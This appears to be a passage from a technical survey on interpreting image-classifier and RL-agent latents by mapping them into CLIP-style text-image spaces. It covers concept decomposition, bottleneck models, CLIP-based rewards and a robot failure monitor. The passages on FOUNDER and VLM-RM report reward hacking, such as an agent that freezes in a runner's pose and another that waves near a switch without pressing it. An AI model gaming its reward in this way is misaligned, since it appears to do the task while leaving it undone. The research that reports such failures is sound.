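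A decomposition can also describe a concept missing from the vocabulary by combining listed ones. SpLiCE represented ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together are more informative than any one alone. Such combinations didn't always work. Many ImageNet classes are species with long names, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

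SpLiCE's sums of word vectors preserved most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no higher than that of sums built from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the reconstruction error to parts of the embedding that carry no meaning. It could also come from concepts that take more than two words to express, and its size doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

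"Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)" tested its method on CLIP's own embeddings. On latents mapped into CLIP's space, SpLiCE's sparsity penalty could also remove a concept that the alignment map predicts poorly. Least squares shrinks such directions the most, so their weights may fall to zero.

Replacing the caption vocabulary with lists written by language models made SpLiCE's results significantly worse. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with that of DN-CBM, which learns its directions from CLIP's embeddings. DN-CBM then names each direction after the word with the nearest text embedding, even if no word on the list fits it well.

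### Deciding that a concept is present

Deciding that a concept is present requires a cut-off score, whereas ranking words only requires comparing their scores. Because words differ in the average and spread of their scores, Moayeri and colleagues set cut-offs in standard deviations from each concept's mean. To find orange cats that were not indoors, they kept images that scored at least three standard deviations above the mean for "cat", at least two above the mean for "orange", and below the mean for "indoors".

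Each condition applies to the whole image, so a grey cat on an orange cushion could pass. An image can also meet the condition for "indoors" without showing an indoor scene, because a score below the mean shows only that the image resembles the phrase less than average. A garden or a close-up with no background could score that low.

A cut-off set k standard deviations above the mean score limits how common a concept can appear. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the scores can reach it, which is 10% for k = 3. The limit does little harm in a search for cats in ImageNet, where they are rare. But if half the frames in an agent's recordings show a cup, a cut-off of three standard deviations will miss at least 80% of those frames. If no frame shows a cup and the scores follow a bell curve, the same cut-off will still select about 13 frames in every 10,000. Taking the mean and standard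 deviation from a separate, varied collection removes the limit, but a change of camera or lighting may then shift the scores. It is safer to set the cut-off using a few labelled frames from the agent's own recordings.

Scores that rank images well can still classify them poorly. The AUROC, or the chance of ranking an image with the attribute above one without it, averaged 0.8 for RIVAL10's 28 attributes. It was at least 0.75 for 72% of them, highest for parts of objects and lowest for colours. If the scores with and without an attribute form two equally wide bell curves with an AUROC of 0.8, a cut-off that catches 80% of the images with the attribute will also flag 36% of those without it. If 10% of images have the attribute, about four out of five flagged images will lack it.

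### Bottleneck models and random words

A concept bottleneck model scores an image for each concept on a list and then classifies it from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. Multiplying a score by its weight gives the concept's contribution to the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained such models on labelled concepts and found them about as accurate as ordinary models on two tasks.

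Moayeri and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. They scored mapped ResNet-50 latents for the 28 attributes and trained a linear layer to predict RIVAL10's ten classes from the scores. It reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that received the true attributes. Each attribute's contribution to the prediction also helped explain mistakes. When the model misclassified a truck as a ship, the attribute that most favoured "ship" over "truck" was "blue", probably because photographs of ships tend to show blue water and sky.

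The 93.8% is surprisingly high for attribute scores with an AUROC of 0.8, but the final layer can learn to use scores that don't match their names. Suppose a latent has two entries, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores s = 2a + b and t = a − b. Then a = (s + t)/3 and b = a − t, so a later layer can recover the whole latent. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) proves more generally that if the latents lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random scores can reproduce the original classifier exactly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, concepts from standard sources did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

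The centres of RIVAL10's ten classes differ along at most nine directions, and 28 random scores can preserve all nine. The bottleneck's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its scores measure the attributes they are named after. The AUROC is better evidence because it compares each score with true labels.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) automated the list as well. GPT-3 proposes concepts for the classes, CLIP scores the training images for each concept, and a new layer learns to predict those scores from another encoder's latents.

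A text query through an alignment map does nearly the same thing. With W = S_xz S_zz⁻¹ from the least-squares fit, the weights of a query for concept vector c are

cᵀW = [Σᵢ (c·xᵢ − c·x̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ] S_zz⁻¹

These are exactly the weights from a regression of CLIP's own score, c·xᵢ, on the latents. The linear probe behind a text query therefore has CLIP's scores as its labels. If CLIP's score for image i equals a correct score plus an error δᵢ, the error changes the weights by

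[Σᵢ δᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ] S_zz⁻¹

Random errors largely cancel in this sum, but errors that correlate with the latent remain. If CLIP scores "boat" too highly whenever an image shows water, and the latent encodes the presence of water, the query for "boat" will partly detect water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derived the same condition for a broad class of losses and tested it on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts. They trained bottlenecks on labels from several sources. For each bottleneck, they compared a trained final layer with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class whenever the concepts are correct.

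| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer classified almost every image correctly in all four cases, whether or not the concepts were right. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, often failed to detect the concepts in these images. Its 85% probably comes mostly from correct answers of "absent", since the fixed rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. Plain shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these models learned from, so errors on ordinary scenes may be smaller.

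One remedy is to limit how many concepts each decision can use. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how many concepts accounted for 95% of a decision. They tested VLG-CBM, a bottleneck that uses labels from Grounding DINO, on photographs of 200 bird species. It nearly matched the original classifier with one or two concepts per decision, but random words did just as well. VLG-CBM searched for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on every image, accuracy fell. Real words then did slightly better than random ones, but only when decisions used few concepts.

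The same group's M-CBM finds the concepts before choosing the words. A sparse autoencoder extracts directions from the classifier's latents, and GPT-4.1 names each direction from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels about a thousand images per concept, and these labels train the bottleneck. With five concepts per decision, M-CBM reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.2% for the label-free method and 76.2% for the original classifier. It also avoids many of the unusable entries in automatically written lists, which for images of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". But M-CBM's names are still guesses, and with ten or more concepts per decision on the bird photographs, random words again did about as well.

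EZPC, the method behind the "bus lane" example, has a similar weakness. It starts with the text encoder's concept vectors and adjusts them until they reproduce CLIP's classifications. Its agreement with CLIP on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 69% with 250 phrases to 89% with 1,000 and 93% with all 4,751. More directions of any kind would preserve more of CLIP's embedding, which has 1,024 entries in this model, so the increase is not a reliable measure of the vocabulary's coverage. After training, a phrase's direction had an average cosine of 0.65 with its original vector, lower than the 0.69 average between the original vectors of different phrases. The phrases may still fit their new directions, but this similarity doesn't establish that.

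In another test, removing the ten concepts that contributed most to a prediction changed 16.9% of predictions, while removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%. This shows that the largest contributions matter most to the total, which would be true whatever the concepts were named.

### An agent that remembered a ball as "miner"

*Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a memory made of words. At each step, the method, SHELM, embeds the agent's view with CLIP's image encoder and retrieves the words with the highest cosine similarity. A frozen language model receives these words as text and turns the history into a vector. A small network trained for the task turns the current view into a second vector, and the agent chooses its action from both.

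The words describe CLIP's embedding of the view rather than the agent's own latent, which an alignment map would take as input. But the words are the only input to the agent's memory, so a person can read exactly what went into it.

SHELM's stored words were hardest to interpret in MiniGrid, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds. In its memory task, the agent sees a green ball or a green key, walks down a corridor, and must choose the matching object at the end, where it can no longer see the first one. SHELM mostly stored the ball as "miner" and the key as "narrow". It still solved the task, because any two different words are enough to tell the objects apart. It matched DreamerV3's performance and learned faster.

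Earlier versions of the method led to a similar conclusion. HELM used a random map to turn views into language-model inputs. The vectors for the ball and the key had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the agent did no better than chance. HELMv2 used CLIP's image encoder, which lowered the similarity to 0.83, and solved the task. In *Toward Semantic History Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) then tried to preserve meaning as well by fitting an orthogonal map from CLIP's space to the language model's word vectors, using the 5,285 words and word fragments in both vocabularies. A random orthogonal map did about as well. They concluded that CLIP helped by separating the two objects rather than by supplying their meaning.

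An ablation in the 2023 paper seems to contradict this, but it may have another explanation. Performance dropped sharply when Paischer and colleagues chose the words through an arbitrary mapping from CLIP's embeddings, which they took as evidence that meaning matters. An orthogonal map preserves every distance, but choosing the nearest words discards small differences. The arbitrary mapping may have given the ball and the key the same words, or given one object different words from step to step. Either would explain the drop, even in a task where the successful agent's words were wrong.

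The words retrieved with CLIP were more accurate in realistic scenes, but the prompt wording mattered. In Avalon, a three-dimensional survival game, generic words such as "screenshot" and "biome" ranked too high. Paischer and colleagues moved these words into the prompts, as in "a screenshot of a" followed by each candidate, so that they applied equally to all candidates. Most of the retrieved words then matched something in the view, which made the memory readable. SHELM scored 0.155 on a scale relative to human play, compared with 0.146 for an agent without memory and 0.168 for DreamerV2. The difference from the agent without memory was not statistically significant, and the game didn't seem to require memory.

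Psychlab's recognition task does require memory, because the agent sees a stream of objects and must indicate whether it has seen each one before, often remembering up to 50. SHELM clearly beat all its competitors after 10 million steps, while both versions of Dreamer did no better than guessing. Most of SHELM's words were correct, and many of the mix-ups came from low image resolution. However, this task also rewards consistency rather than accuracy, since a wrong name works if the same object always gets it and no other object does.

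The agent's success therefore can't show that the stored words are right. Someone reading the memory could check a word such as "miner" by collecting the views that produced it and looking at what they have in common.

### Decoding vectors into open text

A language model can replace the fixed list by generating its own description. Moayeri and colleagues tried this on the vectors that three ImageNet classifiers use to score their classes. They rescaled each vector to resemble an ordinary latent, mapped it into CLIP's space, and passed it to ZeroCap, which uses CLIP to steer the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 completed the prompt "Image of a" with one word, which human judges then compared with photographs of the class.

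| Classifier | Relevant to the photographs | Names the main object or a similar one | Names the main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.5% | 84.6% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 88.4% | 71.4% |
| DINO transformer | 92.2% | 76.5% | 60.5% |

The figures above 92% include words for any object that is common in the photographs. "Freeway" could count for a water tower, and such a word may reveal a background the classifier relies on. Two judges agreed about 89% of the time on whether a word was relevant, but only 54% of the time when choosing among all four possible answers.

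Some of the words look like guesses by the language model. The Swin transformer's vectors for a chiffonier and a Maltese dog both produced "replica", and one classifier's vector for a ballpoint pen produced "glucose". Moayeri and colleagues limited the output to one word to reduce such guesses. That output still comes from a fixed list, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 words and fragments. One result for a platypus was "crocod", the beginning of "crocodile".

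Longer descriptions can express relations, but they can also get them wrong. Paischer and colleagues tried BLIP-2, a captioning model, on views from their agents' environments. It usually recognised shapes, colours and objects but often combined them incorrectly. In MiniGrid, it reported a green square that wasn't there, and in Avalon, it described a frog beside a rock as being on top of it. Such errors are harder to notice than an odd word like "miner" because the caption is fluent.

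Open text is therefore more useful for proposing concepts than for confirming them. A researcher can decode some latents, add the resulting words to the vocabulary, and test each word on other latents with labelled examples. TEXTER already draws up separate candidate descriptions for each image. This reduces the risk of a missing word, but researchers still need to check whether the highest-scoring word is correct.

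## Maps between the latent states of agents and embedding spaces

An alignment map for an agent can use the same least-squares fit as one for an image classifier. The agent's world model computes a latent for each recorded frame, and CLIP's image encoder computes the target embedding for the same frame. But the images and latents differ from a classifier's, and researchers have mostly used such maps to tell agents what to do rather than to interpret the agents.

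### What changes when the source is an agent

Many agents learn in simulators, whose images look unlike most of the photographs CLIP was trained on. *VLM-RM* (2023) used CLIP to score positions in MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The score was correctly highest at the top, but it did not reliably reflect progress on the way up. More realistic textures improved the score. An alignment map reproduces such errors because its targets are CLIP's embeddings of the same images.

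The wording of queries needs adjusting too. In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues found that models trained on images or videos with text are biased towards human actions. They got better results by describing a four-legged robot as a spider, and they used "praying" to ask for a kneeling pose.

An agent's latent also depends on the past, so it can differ between a robot speeding up and one falling over even when the frames are identical. A map fitted to embeddings of single images can lose this difference. Several groups therefore use as the target a video-language model, which places short clips and texts in one space. GenRL uses InternVideo2, which embeds eight frames at a time.

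Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if a researcher splits frames at random between the fitting and test sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the fitting set, and R² comes out too high. Holding out whole episodes avoids this.

When an agent plans, its world model produces latents for futures that haven't happened, so there is no image embedding to compare with the mapped latent. A researcher can still check the map by running the world model on a recorded sequence of actions, mapping the latent it predicts, and comparing the result with the embedding of the recorded frame that followed.

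An affine map has a convenient property for imagined futures. If the world model assigns probabilities pₖ to several possible latents zₖ, then

Σₖ pₖ(Wzₖ + b) = W(Σₖ pₖzₖ) + b

so mapping the average latent gives the average of the mapped latents. A multilayer map generally doesn't have this property. The average has to be read with care, though. If a ball is equally likely to go left or right, the query "ball on the left" gets a middling score, and so might a state in which the ball has certainly stopped in the middle.

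Recordings of agents rarely come with captions. A researcher can fit an alignment map without them, but can't use the corrections for the modality gap that rely on matched images and captions.

### How much of this work is linear

Strictly linear maps from agents' latent states into embedding spaces are rare, and the best-documented maps use multilayer networks. Researchers have fitted linear probes to agents, and affine maps into CLIP are still used for image classifiers, as in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. But it is hard to find a published affine map from an agent's latents to a text-image embedding space that is queried with words. One may well exist, perhaps as a minor detail in a paper about something else.

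The closest linear case involves OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, built on a network that already handles images and text. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) uses linear probes whose predictions lie in the space of a CLIP vision encoder. It proves that the change in an averaged image embedding between two moments is a weighted sum of the changes in the image's patches, and that this still holds after a linear projection with no constant term.

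Predicting changes would also help with text queries. For an affine map,

(Wz₂ + b) − (Wz₁ + b) = W(z₂ − z₁)

so the constant b cancels when we subtract one mapped latent from another. The part of each score that every image shares then cancels too, and a query for "open drawer" measures whether the scene moved towards that phrase. This requires using dot products, since dividing each vector by its own length first would spoil the cancellation.

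Other linear work on robot policies concerns physical quantities. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a policy's representation influences its actions, which change the physical state and so the next representation. They show that some representations allow a linear probe to recover how a quantity will change under a candidate sequence of actions. This is encouraging for linear methods, but a quantity such as a gripper's height has a measured value, whereas a phrase such as "about to fall" has to get its meaning from the text encoder.

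### CLIP similarity as a reward

Agents that learn by trial and error need a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing at each step, but a formula for it is often hard to write. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that learn at several time scales, describes instead using the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a goal and the agent's current observation as the reward. If the goal is a phrase, computing the reward means comparing the same text query with a new observation at every step.

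Lindner and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid in this way, with one-sentence prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned to kneel, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. It could not competently stand on one leg, put its hands on its hips or cross its arms. These tasks had no formula for the correct reward, so people judged the results.

Lindner and colleagues also tried using a second prompt, such as "a humanoid", as a baseline. Let c be the embedding of the goal prompt, c₀ that of the baseline, and x that of the image. The projection of x onto the line through c₀ and c is

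P(x) = c₀ + [(x − c₀)·(c − c₀) / ‖c − c₀‖²] (c − c₀)

The method replaces x with αP(x) + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the image affects the reward only through x·c − x·c₀, which measures how much better the image matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" than "a humanoid". Changes that raise both scores equally, such as a clearer view of the robot, then have no effect. This made the reward in MountainCar easier to learn from.

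Scoring errors also matter more when a text query is used as a reward than when it is used to describe a recording. A description covers states that have already occurred, whereas a learning agent searches for the states that score highest, including ones that score highly by mistake. In preliminary experiments, Lindner and colleagues saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing the task, with smaller CLIP models but not with larger ones. Only the largest CLIP model could teach the humanoid to kneel.

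This method scores images, but an agent that learns from imagined futures has only latents. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested two solutions. One maps each imagined latent into the embedding space and compares it with the text embedding. The other turns the text into a target latent and compares the imagined latents with it.

### GenRL and WM-CLIP

GenRL's world model resembles DreamerV3's, with an image code s and a memory h. But GenRL computes s from the current frame o alone, so all information about the past is in h.

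A network called the connector turns a video embedding x into a sequence of eight image codes. Mazzaglia and colleagues trained it on the agent's own recordings by minimising

Σₜ KL[ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, x) ‖ q(sₜ | oₜ) ]

Here q is the world model's distribution over codes for the real frame, p is the connector's prediction, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The connector is a recurrent network, so each predicted code depends on the one before.

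At test time the user gives a phrase instead of a video. The connector has never received a text embedding, so a second network, the aligner, first moves the text embedding towards the video embeddings. Given captions, one could train the aligner to minimise ‖x − f(c)‖² for a video x and its caption c. Mazzaglia and colleagues had no captions, so they added random noise to video embeddings and trained the aligner to recover the originals.

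The policy then learns in imagination to produce states like the target ones. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the imagined and target codes after both pass through the first linear layer of the image decoder. The decoder can also turn target codes into images, so a user can see what target a prompt has produced before training a policy on it. In Minecraft, these images showed the right kind of landscape but were blurry.

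WM-CLIP works in the reverse direction and is much closer to an alignment map. It learns a function f from the agent's latent to the video embedding by minimising

‖xₜ − f(sₜ, hₜ)‖²

and rewards the agent with the cosine between f(sₜ, hₜ) and the embedding of the prompt. This is the least-squares objective from Moayeri and colleagues' maps. The difference is that f is a network with four layers instead of a matrix and a constant.

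Mazzaglia and colleagues compared the systems on 14 tasks with simulated walkers, a cheetah, a four-legged robot, a stick figure and a robot arm in a kitchen. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to an expert. GenRL scored 0.80 overall and WM-CLIP 0.70. The best of the agents rewarded directly for the similarity between clips and text scored 0.41.

The choice of target model mattered more than the direction of the map. When WM-CLIP used SigLIP, which embeds single images, its score fell to 0.30. It still did well at making the walker stand (1.01), but scored 0.05 for running, compared with 0.70 with InternVideo2. A single image can show whether a robot is upright but often can't show whether it is running. The two target models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video.

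### What WM-CLIP implies for an affine map

WM-CLIP learns a four-layer network, and a linear map is a special case of such a network. If the network could not predict the embeddings even when well trained, an affine map almost certainly couldn't either. But an affine map may fail where the network succeeds, because the network may have computed "running" from joint positions and memory in a way that no weighted sum can match.

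This is a practical concern for GenRL because its image code consists of discrete variables, each represented by a 1 for its current value and 0 for every other value. An affine map therefore looks up a fixed vector for each variable's value and adds these vectors together. Suppose one variable records whether the left leg is forward or back, and another does the same for the right leg. No sum of two such vectors can single out the frames in which the legs are apart, for the same reason that a weighted sum couldn't detect whether two cups match. WM-CLIP's network can single out these frames, but an affine map would succeed only if the code or the memory already contained the combination.

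In a discrete code, the entries for each variable always add up to 1, so S_zz has no inverse no matter how many frames there are, and the fit needs ridge regression.

The scores measure how well agents behave, so they test the map only indirectly. A reward can rank states well enough for an agent to learn to walk even if the map has a low R², and a policy can fail for reasons unrelated to the map. Replacing the four layers with one linear layer and refitting on the same recordings would take little compute and would show how much of the 0.70 depends on the nonlinear layers. The recordings contain between 1.8 and 3.6 million frames for each environment, far more than such a fit needs.

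### Why the modality gap harms only one direction

Mazzaglia and colleagues tested the aligner by removing it from GenRL and adding it to two systems that normally work without it. GenRL's score is slightly lower here, apparently because the averages cover more than the 14 tasks above.

| System | Without aligner | With aligner |
|---|---|---|
| GenRL | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Agent rewarded directly for clip-text similarity | 0.40 | 0.42 |

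Removing the aligner nearly stops GenRL from working but hardly affects the other two systems. Mazzaglia and colleagues attribute the difference to how the text embedding is used: GenRL feeds it to another network, the connector, while the others only compare it with video embeddings.

The algebra supports this. Write the text embedding as c = c* − g, where g is the modality gap and c* is the point on the video side with the same content. For a mapped latent x̂, the score is

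x̂·c = x̂·c* − x̂·g

Video embeddings vary little along the gap, so x̂·g is nearly the same for every state. The gap therefore lowers every reward by about the same amount and keeps the ranking of states the same. If all episodes have the same length, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

The connector has no such protection and, like any network trained only on embeddings from one side of the gap, can respond unpredictably to embeddings from the other side.

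GenRL's collapse is partly due to its nonlinear connector. A linear connector K would turn c* − g into Kc* − Kg, so every phrase would be off by the same vector, Kg. Subtracting the average output for many texts and adding the average output for videos would remove that error. A nonlinear network has no such simple fix, because the error can differ for each phrase.

It may seem odd that an aligner trained on random noise can cross the gap, since noise rarely points in the gap's direction. A calculation suggests how it could. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry, the network that best recovers the original embeddings from noisy ones computes a weighted average of the training embeddings xᵢ,

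f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

If every xᵢ has length 1, then ‖y − xᵢ‖² = ‖y‖² + 1 − 2y·xᵢ, and the weights are proportional to exp(y·xᵢ/σ²). When y is a text embedding, the best possible aligner therefore searches all the recorded clips with it and averages the best matches. The gap multiplies every weight by about the same factor, so it cancels. With σ² = 0.01, a clip with a similarity of 0.30 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.26.

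This is close to replacing a concept vector with the average of the highest-scoring images, and it fails in the same way if no recorded clip matches the phrase. A real aligner's output may also differ from this ideal when the text embedding is far from the video embeddings, because the aligner is a small network trained only near them.

### Recurrent memory and exploited rewards

GenRL's targets are image codes, which describe single frames. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FOUNDER*, argued that this limits the agent to imitating appearances, and they built a system whose targets include the memory. They kept DreamerV3's original design, in which the latent z combines h and s. A network Q maps the embedding xₜ of a recent clip to a distribution over whole latents, and training minimises

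Σₜ KL[ Q(· | xₜ) ‖ q(· | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ]

where the second distribution is the world model's own, given all the frames and actions so far. A second loss term trains another network to reconstruct xₜ from the mapped latent, so that the latent keeps what the clip showed. FOUNDER borrows GenRL's aligner for text prompts.

The other change is the reward. Wang and colleagues trained a network D to estimate how many steps separate two latents, as a fraction of the length of a recording. The target is 1, the maximum, for pairs from different recordings. The reward is −D, so the agent gets more reward when the goal is fewer steps away.

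They compared five systems on 19 tasks given as text. For seven locomotion tasks, they also measured the rank correlation between each system's own reward and the true reward, averaged over episodes.

| System | Reward | Score | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | Cosine between states | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| GenRL, changed reward | Estimated steps to the goal | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| WM-CLIP | Cosine between mapped latent and text | 0.57 | 0.40 |
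| FOUNDER, changed reward | Cosine between states | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| FOUNDER | Estimated steps to the goal | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Neither change helps by itself. Keeping the memory but using cosine rewards gives 0.52, lower than GenRL, and giving GenRL the new reward leaves it at 0.59. The memory alone therefore doesn't explain the 0.81.

Wang and colleagues traced many failures to reward hacking. With cosine rewards, a FOUNDER agent told to run could stand still, and a GenRL agent waved its arm near a light switch without turning it on. The first failure probably occurred because FOUNDER's goal is a single latent. A robot frozen in a runner's pose resembles that latent in most respects and can hold the pose indefinitely. Counting steps distinguishes the frozen robot from a running one, because the frozen robot needs many steps to reach full speed.

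These exploited rewards compared latents with latents, so they are not evidence that agents exploit text queries of mapped latents, which WM-CLIP uses. WM-CLIP's reward followed the true reward much better than GenRL's did. Wang and colleagues take WM-CLIP's low score as a sign that comparisons should happen among the world model's states rather than in the embedding space. Their results give this little support. GenRL also compares states and scored only 0.03 higher, so the form of the reward seems to matter more than the space in which the comparison happens.

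A correlation of 0.40 is still weak for a reward, but it is more acceptable for a tool that helps a person find interesting episodes, because the person can check the results.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy et al., 2026) presents LAGO, a system that uses a world model on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. A single network predicts the next latent when given an action, or a latent some fraction of the way through the task when given an instruction. The instruction's embedding comes from a text-only model instead of a shared text-image space, so the network has to learn from demonstrations which visual states the words describe.

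Barbeau and colleagues describe similarity rewards as brittle and noisy. LAGO outperformed a planner that used these rewards even when the planner knew exactly what each action would do, so errors in predicting outcomes can't explain the planner's weaker result. However, LAGO needs demonstrations labelled with instructions, and a phrase unlike those instructions may not work. An alignment map needs no such labels and accepts any phrase, so it remains attractive for interpretation despite the noise.

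### Predicting inside a space that already has text

A designer can also avoid fitting a map by building the world model inside an embedding model. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model that finds videos that match a text query. It has a frozen vision encoder E, which turns a clip into 1,620 vectors, and a frozen readout B, which condenses them into one embedding that can be compared with text.

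Li and colleagues trained only a predictor P, using videos of robots and no text. Its input is the current frame followed by drawings of the robot arm at five later moments of a candidate movement, on a black background. Its target is the encoder's output for the real video of that movement:

P(E(current frame, drawn arm)) ≈ E(real video)

The drawings show where the arm will go, so the predictor has to infer what happens to everything else. The frozen readout then maps the prediction to an embedding, and the robot carries out the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the instruction's embedding.

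The main test used a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. An instruction might ask the robot to put the cube on the far left onto the flag of a certain country. For each decision, the robot chose from 12 candidate movements. The 288 test tasks used pictures, colours and wording absent from training, but the movements were familiar, so they mostly tested understanding of the instruction.

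| Version | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 87% |
| Predicts the single final embedding | 92% | 61% |
| Predicts video frames and encodes them | 15% | 17% |
| No prediction, only the drawn arm | 8% | 9% |
| Given the true future instead of a prediction | 90% | 93% |

Ten vision-language-action models trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22% on the new tasks. They usually carried out the movements well but chose the wrong cube or picture.

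The 61% is the most relevant result for alignment maps, which also predict one final embedding. This version matched the full system on training tasks and did worse only with new pictures and instructions. Most of the loss was in finding the right destination (66% compared with 88%) rather than in picking up the right cube (91% compared with 99%). Li and colleagues suggest that the single embedding gives the predictor less information about where things are and when they move, though they note that the comparison doesn't establish this. The result is a reason to test an alignment map's queries on scenes unlike those used to fit it, since good results on familiar scenes may not carry over to new ones. The predictor was a large nonlinear network, so an affine map could lose more or less than it did.

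Giving the system the true future also separates the effect of the embedding space from prediction errors. The system succeeded on 93% of the new tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model's space, 33% with the 2-billion-parameter version's, and none with that of Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style contrastive model.

A success rate of zero is surprising, because picking one of 12 movements at random and sticking to it would succeed about 8% of the time. The cause may be that the robot chooses again every 20 steps, so an encoder with an unstable ranking would keep abandoning movements halfway. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen model takes the instruction and the current image together, whereas a CLIP-style text encoder takes only the words. Without the image, "the cube directly to the left of the orange one" doesn't identify a particular cube. Whatever the cause, even a perfectly fitted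 alignment map into a CLIP-style space can't do better on such instructions than the space allows.

Scores often differed only slightly. In a simulated scene with realistic lighting, the system completed all 70 trials from one camera and 65 from the opposite side. All five failures were on "the yellow object", a banana that looked small and shadowed from that side, and the wrong object's cosine score was only 0.002 higher. Averaging the scores from both cameras corrected the mistake. The same averaging could help an agent that has several cameras and a separate alignment map for each.

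### Text embeddings in a robot failure predictor

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) maps a robot policy's latents to text embeddings as part of VLA-TuG, a monitor that warns when a robot is about to fail. At each step, VLA-TuG averages the policy's internal vectors separately for each of the two cameras and for the instruction, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 entries. A recurrent network processes the sequence of these vectors and keeps a state of 256 numbers. From this state, three small networks compute a failure score, a predicted failure type, and a vector of 64 numbers that should match a description of what the robot is doing.

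The descriptions are phrases such as "reaching for mug", which Google's Gemini model wrote for every three seconds of video. Podolinsky and colleagues embedded these phrases with CLIP's text encoder and kept 64 principal components. They then trained the third output with a contrastive loss to make it closer to the embedding of the right phrase than to those of the other phrases in the training set.

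This design avoids the modality gap because its targets are text embeddings, but it needs a caption for every few seconds of recording. The map is also not linear. Because the policy's latents already contain the instruction, a match with the phrase "reaching for mug" could come partly from the word "mug" in that instruction rather than from anything the robot saw.

The monitor worked well overall. For robots asked to use a skill absent from training, it scored 39.0 out of 100 on early detection, compared with 30.1 for the strongest earlier method that learns from latents. The text output doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Podolinsky and colleagues retrained the monitor without it, early detection on unseen simulated tasks changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, within the variation between runs, and accuracy on failure type changed by less than one point on average. Training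 the failure types together with the failure score helped more, adding three to four points.

These comparisons measure how the text output affects the other two outputs. They don't test whether the phrase nearest to the text output correctly describes the robot's action, which anyone using it to interpret the latent would need to know. The compression to 64 numbers also limits how well the latent can be interpreted this way. The principal components come from phrases about reaching, grasping and placing, so two words that differ mainly in other directions of CLIP's space, such as "fragile" and "sturdy", may become almost indistinguishable.

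## Which distinctions survive the map

An alignment map can make two different states of an agent almost indistinguishable. A difference between two latents z₁ and z₂ is a preserved distinction if a probe can still detect it after the map. The constant b cancels, so what remains of the difference is

W(z₁ − z₂)

If this is zero, both latents land on the same point, and no text query, labelled probe or language model can separate them afterwards.

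A map from 2,048 entries to 512 sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, because its output can vary in at most 512 directions. Two latents map to the same point only if their difference lies entirely in the lost directions, which is unusual with real images. More often, part of the difference survives but is too small to detect among other variation in the mapped latents. A constraint like CompAlign's, which keeps the relative lengths of vectors roughly the same, limits the distortion but can't recover the lost directions.

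### Detecting a difference among other differences

Let δ be the average latent of scenes that show a concept minus the average latent of scenes that don't, and let S be the covariance of the latents within each group. Leaving aside the division by the mapped vector's length, a text query with concept vector c separates the two groups by

d = c·Wδ / √(cᵀWSWᵀc)

standard deviations. If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, d = 1.2 gives an AUROC of 0.8, the average for text queries on RIVAL10's attributes.

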